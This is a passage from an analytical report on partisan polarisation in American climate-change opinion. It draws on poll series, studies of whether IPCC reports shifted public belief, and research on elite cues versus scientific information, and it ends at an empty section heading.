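McCright and Dunlap (2011), in *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views*, analysed ten Gallup polls of 1,000 to 1,060 adults each, taken every March from 2001 to 2010. The table combines their results with Guber's figure for 1998 and Gallup's for 2026 to follow one question over 28 years. It shows the share who said the effects of global warming had already begun, next to what the IPCC had concluded by then.

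| Poll | IPCC conclusion by then | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | A discernible human influence on climate (1995) | 46% | 47% | −1 |
| 2001 | Humans contribute significantly to warming (2001) | 60% | 49% | 11 |
| 2008 | Warming is unequivocal (2007) | 76% | 42% | 33 |
| 2010 | No new assessment | 70% | 29% | 41 |
| 2026 | Humans have unequivocally caused warming (2023) | 82% | 28% | 54 |

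The gaps for 2001 to 2010 come from unrounded figures. Gallup reports independents separately in 2026, but McCright and Dunlap seem to have counted independents who lean towards a party as its supporters, which would make their gaps somewhat smaller.

Between 1998 and 2008, the gap between the parties widened mostly because Democratic belief rose by 30 points, while Republican belief fell by about 5. Republican belief then dropped from 42% in March 2008 to 32% in March 2009 and 29% in March 2010, so the split could no longer be described as one party accepting the assessments faster than the other. Since 2010, Democratic belief has risen further and Republican belief has stayed level.

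The timing of the drop rules out some popular explanations. Sceptics emphasised emails leaked from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia, but the leak came in late 2009, after about four-fifths of the fall. Guber suggests that Al Gore's campaigning may have emboldened opponents, but Republican belief was 45% before his 2006 documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* and 46% the following March, so any such effect was slow to appear. The year of the steepest fall included a financial crisis and the election of Barack Obama, who favoured action on climate. A yearly poll cannot separate their effects, but Democratic belief also fell that year, by 8 points, which suggests that the economy or some other shared cause explains part of the change.

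Opinion about the cause of warming followed a similar course. In 2001, the year of the IPCC's third report, 61% of Americans and 52% of Republicans attributed recent warming mainly to human activity, so on this measure the lag from the report to 50% acceptance was zero for both groups. The national share had fallen to 50% by 2010, and Republican acceptance also later fell.

McCright and Dunlap tested whether other differences between the parties, such as age, income, race or religion, could explain the split. They used two questions about belief and two about concern, and compared both the parties and liberals with conservatives on each. In all eight tests, the divide grew significantly over the decade after they controlled for those other differences. They call this polarisation, but they define it as opinion becoming more closely tied to party or ideology, which this report calls partisan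 sorting. Each poll interviewed new people, so some of the Republican decline could come from believers leaving the party.

Guber's comparison shows the split went beyond climate. For about 900 people from each poll, she combined worry about the six environmental problems into a score from 0 to 18. She then estimated how far a liberal Democrat's score would differ from that of a conservative Republican of the same age, education, income, race and sex.

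| Gallup poll | Difference on the 18-point scale | Share of variation the model explains |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.03 | 2% |
| 2000 | 2.13 | 5% |
| 2010 | 4.46 | 16% |

By 2010 the parties also differed over air pollution and the loss of tropical rainforests, but global warming divided them most. It divided them more than any of the dozen or so other national problems in that year's poll, including health care, terrorism and illegal immigration. But the model left 84% of the variation in worry unexplained, so many people did not fit their party's pattern.

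### More education, wider gap

A lack of exposure or understanding does not seem to fully explain why Republicans doubted the assessments. Over the decade that McCright and Dunlap studied, 79% of Democrats with a college degree said that the effects of warming had begun, compared with 59% of those without one. Among Republicans, the figures were 45% and 40%. Democrats who said they understood global warming very well were more likely than other Democrats to say its effects had begun (79% to 62%), but Republicans who said they understood it very well were less likely than other Republicans to say so (37% to 44%).

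People who say they understand an issue may not, and a committed sceptic may feel very well informed. Guber also notes that Krosnick and colleagues had earlier found the opposite pattern, with the parties diverging more among people who said they knew little. Perhaps the less informed were still forming opinions in 1997, while by 2010 paying attention to the issue mostly meant hearing one's own side.

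Education still predicts acceptance of human-caused warming among Democrats but not among Republicans. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026) reports that 90% of Democrats with a postgraduate degree say human activity is the main cause of warming, compared with 63% of those with no more than a high school education. Among Republicans, the figure is about 20% at every level of education. Highly educated Republicans are the most likely to name natural patterns as the cause.

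### Where opinion stands in 2026

Three surveys in the spring of 2026 asked Americans whether humans are the main cause of warming. Gallup found in early March that 64% thought so. Pew Research Center found 48% later the same month, among 3,524 adults. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), by climate communication researchers at Yale and George Mason universities, found 59% among 1,068 adults in April. Public opinion is unlikely to have moved 16 points within a month, so the gap between Gallup and Pew probably comes partly from how they record answers. Gallup reports answers for only two causes, human pollution and natural changes, and almost everyone chose one. Pew also records people who see no solid evidence of warming (12% of its sample) and people who are not sure (17%).

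Whether half the public has accepted the IPCC's central finding therefore depends on the poll question. At least 60% have accepted it on Gallup's question since 2016. On Pew's, the share has stayed between 45% and 53% over the same ten years, while the IPCC went from calling human influence extremely likely to be the main cause of recent warming to calling it unequivocal. Both firms find a very wide party gap. Pew, which counts independents with the party they lean towards, puts it at 54 points and has found a gap of at least 46 points in every survey since 2016.

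Worry has risen over the same period. In Gallup's polling, which goes back to 1989, 44% of Americans now worry "a great deal" about global warming, close to the record of 46% in 2020 and up from a low of 25% in 2011. The increase came from Democrats and independents. From 2009 to 2016, an average of 49% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans worried a great deal. Since 2017 the averages have been 69% and 11%, and the Republican share fell to a new low of 6% in 2026.

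Even reports of personal experience differ by party. Muhlenberg College's *National Survey on Energy and the Environment Key Findings Report, Fall 2025* found that eight in ten Democrats said they had felt the effects of climate change, compared with a third of Republicans. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026), which draws on the same Pew survey, reports that 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans want the federal government to do more. Pew has asked that question for ten years, and the gap has never been less than 51 points.

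Republicans are less united than these averages suggest. Moderate and liberal Republicans are about twice as likely as conservative ones to say humans are the main cause of warming (31% to 14%). About four in ten Republicans under 30 say so, compared with 8% of those 65 and over. Age makes no difference among Democrats. Young Republicans may keep their views as they age, which would slowly narrow the gap between the parties, or they may come to agree with older Republicans. Pew has found no overall change among Republicans since 2016.

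Americans are also hearing less about global warming. In 2026, only 39% said they heard about it in the media at least once a month, down 18 points from the peak a few years earlier. Worry stayed high even as coverage declined.

### What people think scientists think

The public has consistently been slower to accept that scientists agree about global warming than to accept that it is happening. Guber reports that by the spring of 2010 Americans had become less convinced that scientists agreed, although the IPCC had called the evidence of warming unequivocal three years before. Nisbet and Myers, who reviewed twenty years of polls in 2007, had warned in their Big Think commentary that public support for policy would probably be weak and volatile as long as people remained confused about where experts stood.

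In April 2026, 54% of Americans said most scientists think global warming is happening, 25% thought there was a lot of disagreement among scientists, and 19% did not know enough to say. Studies that Yale and George Mason cite found that between 90% and 100% of climate scientists accept the stronger claim that humans are causing the warming.

In the same survey, 68% believed that warming is happening, so at least 14% of Americans must believe it without thinking that most scientists do. For them, awareness of a consensus cannot have led to the belief. The lag in perceived consensus is also much longer. More than a decade after the 1995 report, the public was still unsure whether most scientists agreed, and 31 years after it, only a small majority thinks they do.

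### Outside the United States

The IPCC publishes the same reports for everyone, so comparing countries helps show how much of the American split comes from the science itself. *Relationships among conspiratorial beliefs, conservatism and climate scepticism across nations* (Hornsey, Harris and Fielding, 2018) measured how closely ideology predicted doubts about climate change in the United States and 24 other countries. The link was stronger and more consistent in the United States than elsewhere, and weak in most of the other countries.

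Western Europe was also divided over climate change. In a 2016 study of European Union survey data, McCright, Dunlap and Marquart-Pyatt found that people on the left in 14 Western European countries believed in climate change more strongly, and supported action more, than people on the right. They found no such divide in the formerly communist member states, probably, they thought, because climate was a minor political issue there and "left" and "right" meant something different. A lack of division may therefore mean only that an issue has not yet become politically contested. The study measured ideology, not party, so its results cannot be compared directly with the American party gaps.

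McCright and Dunlap cite research from 2003 which found that American newspapers were more likely than those in other developed countries to present climate science as uncertain. It also found that Americans were less informed than Europeans about the causes of warming and less supportive of the Kyoto Protocol.

### Weighing the explanations

Scholars have offered several explanations for the American split. Each has to account for why the parties' supporters did not differ in 1990 and why their counterparts in many other countries differ much less.

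Cost is the most obvious difference between ozone and climate, but it does not fully explain the partisan split over climate science. Cheap substitutes existed for the chemicals that deplete ozone, whereas cutting carbon emissions is expensive and calls for regulation and international treaties. American conservatives tend to oppose such measures on principle, so they had a motive to question findings that seemed to require them. This fits the evidence that liberals and conservatives disagreed about environmental policy before they disagreed about the problem. But European governments also adopted costly climate policies, without an equal division over the science. Cost also does not explain why people who disliked the policy came to doubt that the world was warming, when they could have accepted the finding and opposed the treaty.

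Organised doubt is part of the explanation. McCright and Dunlap describe a coordinated campaign, begun in the early 1990s by conservative foundations and think tanks with support from oil and coal companies, to discredit the evidence for climate change and so weaken the case for regulation. The campaign promoted a small number of dissenting scientists. McCright (2009) notes in *Social Bases of Climate Change* that most of them benefited substantially from ties to fossil-fuel associations and conservative think tanks. Because American journalists were used to giving both sides of a dispute, they gave the dissenters far more coverage than their scientific standing warranted. One would expect such a campaign to depress perceived scientific consensus in particular, and this has indeed been slow to rise.

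The timing of the industry-funded campaign against climate science matches the party split only loosely. The campaign was well under way by 1992, yet in 1998 Republicans were as likely as Democrats to say that the effects of warming had begun. After Kyoto, many fossil-fuel companies, though not ExxonMobil, stopped attacking the science and began advertising their environmental credentials. The party gap grew fastest after that. Company money is still part of the explanation, because the think tanks continued their campaign and industry lobbying increased again under Obama. But it did not rise and fall with Republican opinion.

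Changes in the parties' positions fit the dates better. Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, and their leaders began to challenge climate science there and to promote the dissenters' claims. In the 2000 presidential election, Gore, the politician most closely identified with the issue, ran against George W. Bush, who questioned the evidence. Voters who had never thought of global warming as a partisan issue could now see where each party's leaders stood, and the gap opened over the following years. Guber's finding that the parties also diverged over rainforests and air pollution supports this account, because party sorting on the environment in general would make Republicans worry less about rainforests, while a campaign against climate science would not do so by itself.

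Climate was nonetheless the most divisive issue Gallup listed, and the explanations for this depend on one another. Republican politicians could hardly have disputed the IPCC's findings for so long without the experts and arguments that the think tanks supplied. The think tanks, in turn, had reached few ordinary Republicans until politicians took up their case. Politicians also respond to voters, so the polls alone cannot establish who followed whom. McCright and Dunlap observe that by 2010 scepticism about climate change had become a test that Republican candidates had to pass.

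## Did any IPCC report measurably change what the public believed?

Pollsters recorded rises in concern about climate change around some IPCC releases, but no one seems to have traced a lasting change in belief to a single report. A report can change beliefs directly only if news organisations cover it, people notice the coverage, and some of them change their minds and don't change back. Researchers have good evidence on coverage and attention, some on awareness and concern, and very little on belief.

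### Coverage and attention

The IPCC did little to publicise its early reports, and up to 2007 it issued no press releases about them because some governments would have thought it improper to highlight particular findings. It now gives journalists advance copies, trains its authors for interviews and streams its press conferences. Lynn and Peeva (2021), in *Communications in the IPCC’s Sixth Assessment Report cycle*, write that the physical science volume of August 2021 broke all records for coverage of an IPCC report. Both worked for the IPCC but wrote in a personal capacity.

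William Anderegg of Princeton and Gregory Goldsmith of Oxford used Google searches to measure how much attention such coverage attracts. They tracked searches for "global warming", "climate change" and related terms in English, Chinese and Spanish from 2004 to 2013 (Kelly, *Public interest in climate change unshaken by scandal, but unstirred by science*). Searches began to climb after Al Gore's documentary came out in 2006, kept climbing when the IPCC released its fourth report in 2007, and have declined since. Hope (2014), in *What Google searches can (and can’t) reveal about climate skepticism*, reports that searches for "global warming" also spiked around the release of IPCC reports, but that after big events they fell significantly within weeks, often to a lower level than before.

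The researchers mainly wanted to know whether bad publicity had done lasting harm. They examined the leak of the University of East Anglia emails, which the press called "climategate" and in which investigators later found no misconduct. They also examined the news, soon after the leak, that the IPCC's 2007 report had overstated how fast Himalayan glaciers would melt. Searches for "climategate" had a half-life of six days and fell to 10% of their peak after 22 days. People searched for "global warming hoax" more in the year before the two stories than in the year after.

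The psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky replied in the same journal. His *Conspiratory fascination versus public interest* (2014) compared the public's brief interest in the emails with activity on blogs sceptical of climate science, where interest kept growing, as DeSmog's *Climate Deniers Still Tout Debunked Conspiracy 5 Years On* (2014) reports. A falling national average can therefore hide a small group that stays absorbed in a story for years. Such a group may have more influence than its size suggests if politicians and commentators use its arguments.

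Search data cannot show what people believe. Someone who types "global warming hoax" may want proof of a hoax or a rebuttal, and Goldsmith warned Hope against inferring people's motives from their searches. He and Anderegg also caution in their article that the data give no insight into changes of opinion. The searches do show that most people's interest in both good and bad publicity about climate science faded within weeks.

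Social media interactions are a second measure of attention. The firm NewsWhip counted likes, comments and shares for news stories published in the first three days after three IPCC releases. Axios' *Internet response to dire UN climate report was muted vs. 2018* gives 1.76 million for the 2018 report on warming of 1.5°C, 286,000 for a 2019 report on land, and 985,000 for the August 2021 volume. The 2021 report had record coverage but drew little more than half the reaction of the 2018 one. One person can account for many interactions, so the totals do not measure how many people noticed. The two most popular stories of 2021, from the BBC and USA Today, led with "code red for humanity", a phrase that came from the UN Secretary-General, not the IPCC.

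### Awareness and concern in August 2021

The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 2,200 American adults between 11 and 15 August 2021, starting two days after the report's release. Morning Consult's *Sobering Findings From IPCC’s Landmark Climate Report Leave Public Worried About Impacts* reports that 13% had seen, read or heard "a lot" about the report and 36% "some". A quarter had heard "not much" and another quarter "nothing at all". If hearing at least "some" counts as awareness, about half of Americans became aware of the report within a week, a very short lag, but the share falls to 13% if only "a lot" counts.

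Democrats were more than twice as likely as Republicans to have heard a lot about the report (19% to 8%). Television coverage is one likely reason. The progressive campaign group Media Matters found that nearly all the major networks gave the report significant coverage on the day of its release, but Fox News, which many Republicans prefer, did not. Among people who had heard at least something, 60% said the findings worried them, and only 29% said "surprised" described their response well. The report probably confirmed what many of them already thought, so it was less likely to change their minds.

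Concern rose a little. Morning Consult's *Summer of Disaster Has Barely Moved the Needle on U.S. Climate Concern* (2021) reports that between 38% and 42% of adults were "very concerned" about climate change in weekly polls from late May to early August, and 45% were in the survey after the IPCC report's release. The rise was probably more than chance, since 45% is 5 points above the middle of the summer range and 3 points above its top, and 3 points is roughly the margin of error for the difference between two polls of this size. News of heatwaves, floods and wildfires had not raised concern earlier in the summer, which makes the report a more plausible cause. But concern had been higher in September 2020, when 48% said, in answer to a similar question, that they were very concerned about climate change's effect on the environment. A single poll also cannot show whether the rise lasted beyond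 that week.

A larger jump occurred in Britain, in the share of people who considered the issue important. Each month the polling firm Ipsos asks about 1,000 British adults which issues facing the country they consider important. In Ipsos MORI's *Issues Index August 2021* (2021), 32% named pollution, the environment or climate change, twice the share in July. Utility Week's *Spike in public concern over climate change* notes that this was the second-highest figure since 1988, after 35% in July 1989. Stephen Fisher, a specialist in public opinion at Oxford, told The Independent that the finding was remarkable but "just one poll". He noted that the June figure was 21%, so part of the jump was a recovery from a low figure in July.

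The IPCC published its report on the fourth day of the eight-day survey, so some respondents must have answered before it came out. In Ipsos' *Public concern about climate change and pollution doubles to a near-record level* (2021), the researcher Mike Clemence linked the jump to the IPCC report and to news of fires and floods around the world, and said that worry had been building since about 2015. Two years later, in a month when the IPCC published no report, Ipsos (2023) recorded a jump almost as large amid news of extreme heat and wildfires.

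| Month | Share of Britons naming the environment | IPCC report that month |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 21% | No |
| July 2021 | 16% | No |
| August 2021 | 32% | Yes |
| July 2023 | 12% | No |
| August 2023 | 25% | No |

The 2023 figure was the highest since November 2021, so the share must have stayed below it from December 2021 to July 2023. The IPCC published two more volumes and the Synthesis Report in that time, but the share never reached 25%. This makes it harder to attribute most of the August 2021 jump to that year's report.

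### Belief and whether it lasted

British polls from 2013 and 2014 come closer to measuring belief. When the IPCC published its fifth report on the physical science in September 2013, claims that the earth's temperature had barely risen for 15 years caused controversy. In a survey shortly afterwards, 47% said the threat of climate change was as real as scientists had said, and 39% said concerns had been exaggerated. By the time the next volume came out the following spring, the figures were 54% and 31%, according to YouGov's *Trust in climate scientists has recovered since controversies last year*.

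YouGov interprets this as trust recovering after the controversy. If so, releasing a report can temporarily reduce acceptance by giving critics a chance to be heard. But the comparison starts after the September report, so it cannot show that trust had fallen. Belief that humans are changing the climate averaged 54% over five surveys in those twelve months, and YouGov describes it as stable. The controversy may have affected how people felt about scientists' warnings without changing their beliefs about the cause of warming.

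Over a longer period, belief in Norway hardly changed. The University of Bergen's *Norwegian climate attitudes* reports that 66% of Norwegians in 2013 said the climate was changing and that humans had a large impact on it, and 68% said so in 2021. Between those years, the IPCC completed its fifth assessment and published the 1.5°C report, which drew far more reaction on social media than its successors. If either report caused a large rise in belief, something else must have offset it by 2021.

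The sixth assessment also did not stop a decline in people's sense of duty to act. Ipsos' *People and Climate Change* (2026) found that the share of people who agreed that individuals would be failing future generations by not acting against climate change had fallen since 2021 in every country surveyed in both years. This decline does not show that people doubt the science, because they may feel less personally responsible for other reasons, such as believing that governments should act instead.

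### Did hearing about a report cause concern?

Two Norwegian studies compared people who had heard of the 2018 report with people who had not. Ogunbode, Doran and Böhm (2020), in *Exposure to the IPCC special report on 1.5 °C global warming*, surveyed a nationally representative sample. People who had heard of the report saw climate change as a greater threat and were more concerned about it. These links were somewhat weaker among people on the political right, and people who placed themselves on the far right were no more concerned if they had heard of the report than if they had not.

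Doran, Ogunbode and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to and learning from the IPCC special report on 1.5 °C*, similarly found that Norwegians who had heard of the report were more likely to support protests for stronger government action, to plan on joining them, and to support policies to limit climate change. The researchers also asked people what they had learned from or about the report. The largest group of answers were judgements, most often that the crisis was serious and sometimes that the information was not credible. Many people seem to have come away with an impression of the report more than with any particular finding.

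Neither comparison shows that the report made people more concerned, because people who were already concerned may have been more likely to notice it. *Drivers of Public Attitudes towards Small Wind Turbines in the UK* raises the same problem about a British survey in which people who felt well informed about climate change worried about it more.

Even if the August 2021 report changed nobody's mind, an American survey taken after its release would find a 10-point gap in the share of people very concerned about climate change between those who had heard a lot about the report and everyone else. Before the release, about 61% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans were very concerned, taking the middle of each party's summer range. At the rates Morning Consult found, 19 out of 100 Democrats and 8 out of 100 Republicans would hear a lot about the report. If nobody changed their mind, about 49%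 of those 27 people would be very concerned, compared with 39% of the other 173.

Researchers can remove that gap by comparing Democrats with Democrats and Republicans with Republicans. But within each party, the most concerned people are probably also the most likely to read about climate change, and controls for age, education or party do not fully capture how concerned someone was beforehand. The weaker link on the right could mean that the report persuaded fewer people there, or that more of the right-wing people who noticed it were sceptics looking for something to dispute.

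A panel survey, which questions the same people before and after a report's release, would show whose beliefs had changed. The published evidence on the IPCC reports of 2021 to 2023 seems to consist of polls that drew a new sample each time, such as those by Morning Consult and Ipsos.

### How small an effect could a poll detect?

Even a well-timed pair of polls would miss a modest effect. Suppose that 13% of the public hear of a report, and that 10% of those people come to accept its main finding as a result. The national figure rises by 0.13 × 0.10 = 0.013, or 1.3 points. A pollster interviews 1,000 people before the release and a different 1,000 afterwards. If about half the public accept the finding, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two polls is

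1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.044,

or 4.4 points. The true change is less than a third of that. The pollster would find a statistically significant rise only about one time in twelve, and more than a quarter of the time the second poll would show lower acceptance than the first. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, the pollster would need about 23,000 people in each poll.

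A panel survey, which interviews the same people before and after a report, would have a smaller margin of error because most people give the same answer both times. But some people change their answers for no particular reason. If 5% of a panel of 1,000 switched in each direction regardless of the report, the margin of error would be about 2 points, still too wide to detect a 1.3-point change.

Two ordinary polls that show no measurable effect still rule out a large one. To raise the national figure by 4.4 points, a third of the people who had heard of the report in this example would have had to change their minds. If 49% of the public had heard of it, the share who heard at least "some" in August 2021, about one in eleven of them would have been enough. The absence of a jump is therefore more informative after a widely noticed report than after an obscure one.

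Such a result does not prove that the report persuaded nobody. Shifts in opposite directions can cancel out, as those among strong Democrats and strong Republicans may partly have done during the Kyoto debate of 1997. Small effects can also add up. Five reports that each raised acceptance by 1.3 points would raise it by 6.5 points in total if nobody changed back, yet comparing ordinary polls from before and after each report would probably miss every increase. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The hidden consensus on climate change* (2026), which draws on the World Risk Poll, concludes that on one of its measures public opinion is "catching up with the science". Many IPCC reports may have contributed to that trend, but so may personal experience of the weather, schooling and politics, and the trend alone cannot show how much each contributed.

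### Governments, courts, schools and journalists

A report can also affect people who never hear of it. *Communications* (2022), a chapter in a book edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, notes that the IPCC says its primary audiences are governments and the United Nations. Lynn and Peeva credit the fifth assessment with providing the scientific foundation for the Paris Agreement of 2015. Governments had other reasons to sign, so nobody can say how different the agreement would have been without the report. But a law that results from a treaty changes what people buy and pay, whatever they think of the science, as the American ban on CFC sprays did.

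Courts and research funders use such reports as well. Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, cite research on the use of international organisations' reports as evidence in court. They also draw on a survey of 225 IPCC authors to argue that the IPCC's reports shape how countries fund research. Governments also influence the reports. Their comments on the draft summary of the 2022 volume on mitigation were more likely to succeed if the relevant section had authors from the same country. A government that helped to shape a summary may find it easier to act on, but a critic could also cite this finding as a reason to distrust the text.

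Any effect through schools would be slow to appear. The Office for Climate Education wrote a Summary for Teachers of the 1.5°C report, in plainer language than the IPCC's approval procedure allows. A pupil who was 12 in 2018 was not old enough for the adult samples most pollsters use until 2024, when no one would think to connect the pupil's answers with that report. The summary shows only that the findings can reach the public through schools. Measuring its effect would require comparing pupils whose teachers used it with those whose teachers did not.

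Journalists probably reach the most people. NatCen (2023) observes that Britain's mainstream media now rarely give time to debate over whether climate change is real. If successive IPCC reports helped persuade editors that the question was settled, they may have changed what millions of people took for granted, but there would be no particular date around which polls could have measured the effect. Editors may equally have been responding to their audiences or to the weather. Opponents have also changed their arguments. In 2021 the Global Warming Policy Foundation, a British group known for its scepticism about climate science, became Net Zero Watch and moved from disputing temperatures to disputing the economic impact of climate policy.

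The 1.5°C report is the most likely to have influenced the public in this indirect way. Lynn and Peeva write that it transformed public interest in global warming, though they cite no opinion polls. Axios says it helped fuel the youth protests associated with Greta Thunberg. Much of its influence came through the Guardian, which combined two statements in the report into a warning that there were only 12 years left to limit a climate catastrophe. The World Economic Forum, the UN Environment Programme and activist groups such as Extinction Rebellion repeated the figure. Some prominent climate scientists objected that there was no "cliff edge" after 12 years, but the IPCC issued no official clarification.

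A protester who learned about the 12 years from a placard might truthfully have told a pollster that they had heard nothing about any IPCC report. The report would have made them more concerned, but they would have believed something that was not in it.

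## Do people take their beliefs about risks from politicians or from scientists?

Few people read scientific assessments, so most learn of the findings from others, such as journalists, teachers or politicians. American research on climate change suggests that once the parties disagree, politicians have more influence than scientists on what people believe and how much they worry. Scientists can easily change what people think experts believe, but this changes people's own beliefs only slightly.

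### How leaders' messages become opinions

The political scientist John Zaller set out the best-known model of how leaders shape opinion in his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. He argued that most people answer survey questions by drawing on "considerations", reasons to answer one way or the other, rather than on settled answers. In his model, people gather and use these considerations in three steps.

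People first receive messages, meaning they come across and understand them. Those who follow politics closely receive more. People then accept or reject each message. They reject messages that conflict with their political leanings, but only if they notice the conflict, which usually requires an elite cue, such as the party of the politician who is speaking. Attentive people notice more of these cues. When a pollster calls, people sample from the considerations that come to mind, often the most recent.

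A simple version of the model shows why attention can divide people. Suppose Democratic leaders say that global warming is dangerous exactly as often as Republican leaders say that it is exaggerated. A person receives any one message with probability *a*, accepts every message received from their own side, and accepts one from the other side with probability 1 − *a*, because the attentive are better at spotting the cue. For each pair of messages, a Democrat then stores on average *a* reasons to worry and *a*(1 − *a*) reasons not to. The share of a Democrat's considerations that favour worry is

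*a* / [*a* + *a*(1 − *a*)] = 1 / (2 − *a*).

For a Republican the share is (1 − *a*) / (2 − *a*), so the gap between the parties is *a* / (2 − *a*). If people answer a survey by drawing one consideration at random, these shares are also the percentages who will say they are worried.

| Attention (*a*) | Democrats worried | Republicans worried | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 47% | 5 |
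| 0.5 | 67% | 33% | 33 |
| 0.9 | 91% | 9% | 82 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. The chance of receiving a message cancels out of the formula, so the gap between the parties' supporters grows with attention whenever attentive people are better at resisting the other side's messages. If the leaders of both parties say that warming is dangerous, Republicans have no cue to resist the message, and the attentive supporters of both parties are the most likely to accept it. So when leaders change what they say, attention to politics can go from uniting the parties' supporters in one decade to dividing them in the next, even if the science and the people stay the same.

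### Attentive conservatives before and after the parties split

Republican leaders changed their message. In 1990 the House of Representatives voted 401 to 25 for amendments to the Clean Air Act that covered acid rain and ozone depletion, among other things (Guber, 2017, *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change*). Jim Inhofe, a Republican from Oklahoma, was one of the bill's sponsors. In February 2015 Inhofe, by then chairman of the Senate's environment committee, threw a snowball on the Senate floor to cast doubt on global warming. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, counted 182 members of that Congress who denied warming or questioned the human role in it, all of them Republicans.

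Americans who pay attention to politics have divided as Zaller's model predicts. In the Gallup polls that McCright and Dunlap analysed, the parties differed most among the college-educated, and The Monkey Cage's *You Want More Epistemic Closure?* (2011) reports the same pattern for liberals and conservatives. But education is only a rough measure of attention to politics, and it comes with other differences, such as skill in argument, that might also divide people.

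A comparison over time is a better test. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that exposure to the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change. In the 1990s, however, before the media presented climate as a party issue, politically attentive conservatives were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about global warming. If attention simply made conservatives better at arguing against unwelcome science, attentive conservatives should have been more sceptical then too. The United States was the only country he compared where conservatives interested in politics were more sceptical than other conservatives and liberals interested in politics were more convinced than other liberals.

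Tesler used evolution as a second check because American conservatives also doubt it. Following the news had no influence on their views of evolution. A national survey experiment also suggested that Americans would doubt human-caused warming less if more Republicans in Congress believed in it, but that growing agreement in Congress about evolution would not reduce doubts about evolution. Conservatives can therefore reject a scientific finding without taking their lead from politicians, though politicians seem to have mattered a good deal on climate.

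### What moved concern from one quarter to the next

The share of Americans who told Gallup they worried "a great deal" about climate change rose from 26% in 2004 to 41% in 2007, then fell to 28% in 2010, according to The Journalist's Resource. In *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012) tried to explain such swings using data from 74 surveys between January 2002 and December 2010.

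The surveys asked different questions, so the researchers could not simply average the percentages. They used a method devised by the political scientist James Stimson, which relies only on changes within each question. If 30% say yes to one firm's question in spring and 33% say yes to the same question in autumn, that series has risen by a tenth. The method combines such ratios from all the surveys into one score for each quarter, giving 36 scores over nine years. The researchers then used regression to estimate how much each of several influences contributed to changes in the score. Solving for Pattern's *Robert Brulle* (2013) lists what they counted, and *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (Brulle and Jenkins, 2012) summarises the effects.

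| Influence | What the researchers counted | Estimated effect on concern |
|---|---|---|
| Elite cues | Statements on climate by each party in Congress, votes on climate bills, hearings | The largest |
| Economy and war | Unemployment, national income, oil price, American war deaths | Recession and war lowered it |
| Media coverage | Stories on network television news, in the New York Times and in three news magazines | Significant |
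| Advocacy | Stories in environmental and conservative magazines, New York Times mentions of *An Inconvenient Truth* | Little, apart from a strong but brief rise after the film |
| Scientific information | Articles in the journal *Science*, stories in popular science magazines, releases of major assessments | Slight |
| Weather | Official measures of extreme heat, heavy rain and drought | None |

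The two strongest influences on concern were both cues from politicians. Concern rose when Democrats in Congress issued more statements calling for action, and fell when Republicans voted more heavily against environmental bills. Media coverage also affected concern, but the amount of coverage depended largely on politicians' actions and the state of the economy. The whole model accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in concern.

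Brulle told the broadcaster PBS that October that there was no relationship at all between scientific information and concern. His published summary with Jenkins is more cautious and reports a slight effect from major scientific reports and from articles in popular science magazines. Brulle pointed out that the supply of information had only increased, while concern had risen and fallen. This is a good reason to doubt that information caused the swings, but it is much weaker evidence about the average level of concern, which twenty years of scientific findings may have raised.

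The researchers' categories also overlap. They counted mentions of *An Inconvenient Truth* as advocacy, but in the film Al Gore, a former Democratic vice-president, explains climate science. Viewers who came out worried had therefore learned from both a politician and scientists.

Carmichael and Brulle (2017), in *Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern*, extended the series to cover 52 quarters, from 2001 to 2013. They also scored the tone of press releases and editorials, giving 1 to items that supported climate science or climate action and 0 to items that opposed them. They used structural equation modelling to estimate chains of influence, such as politicians affecting coverage and coverage affecting concern. As in the earlier study, elite cues and the economy affected public concern, and media coverage was largely a product of both. Unlike in the earlier study, weather had an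 effect and scientific information did not.

### Did politicians lead opinion or follow it?

The change in the result for weather is a reason to treat all these estimates carefully. There are only 36 quarterly scores, and neighbouring quarters resemble each other. If concern and a possible cause each had a correlation of 0.7 with their own values a quarter earlier, the 36 quarters would give about as much information about the link between them as 12 independent observations. The researchers also had at least 18 measures to choose from. A model with 18 unrelated measures would explain about half the variation in 36 independent scores by chance alone, so a figure of nearly 80% is weaker evidence than it seems.

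In a note, Brulle and colleagues report a stricter test of whether politicians' behaviour explains concern, in which the model also accounts for the level of concern in the previous quarter. None of the influences they studied remained statistically significant. They defend leaving the earlier level out because including it can absorb real effects when the causes themselves follow trends, a recognised objection for which they cite methodological work. Still, their main finding depends on whether the model includes the earlier level, and either choice is defensible.

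Republican voting against environmental bills increased from 2008 and reached a record in 2010, just as unemployment rose and the economy shrank. Public concern fell over the same period. Because the data include only one such episode, a regression cannot separate the effect of the votes from that of the recession with much confidence.

Politicians also watch polls. Members of Congress have more reason to speak about climate when voters are already worried, and less to lose by voting against a climate bill when voters have stopped caring. Either habit would produce the correlations in the regressions, even if politicians had no influence on voters. Carmichael and Brulle describe their results as initial and tentative. They concede that their longer series is still too short for robust conclusions about causality, and warn that their fullest model probably has too many variables for 52 cases.

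Because a national score can also hide opposite changes in the two parties, Carmichael, Brulle and Huxster (2017) analysed concern about climate change separately among Democrats and Republicans for 2001 to 2014. New scientific information raised concern among Democrats, the party whose leaders endorsed it, and had no influence on Republicans. Extreme weather did not raise concern in either party. Coverage in partisan media strengthened the views of audiences who already agreed, and Republicans became less concerned when liberal media covered climate change.

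The regressions are good evidence that concern, climate coverage and party conflict rose and fell together, but evidence that politicians' words change minds has to come from experiments.

### When the other party sends the message

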